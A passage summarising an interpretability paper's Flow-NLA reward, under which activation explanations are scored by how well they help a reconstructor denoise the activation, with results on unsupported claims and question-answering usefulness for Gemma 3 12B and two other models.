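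The same paper tries a different reward, called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation mixed with random noise, and must remove the noise. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the better the reconstructor does this, across a range of noise levels. An explanation therefore gets credit for ruling out possible activations even if the average of the remaining ones stays the same. In the earlier example with four directions, "horizontal" earned nothing under the ordinary reward but earns about 1 bit under this one, the amount of information it carries.

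For Gemma 3 12B, 61% of claims were unsupported or contradicted with the new reward, compared with 78% with the ordinary one. The explanations were about equally useful for answering questions about the text, at 83.8% and 84.2%. Results for the other two models were similar. It is unclear why the new reward produced fewer false claims, since it doesn't check claims against the text either. The researchers caution that differences in how they ran the models may account for part of the improvement.
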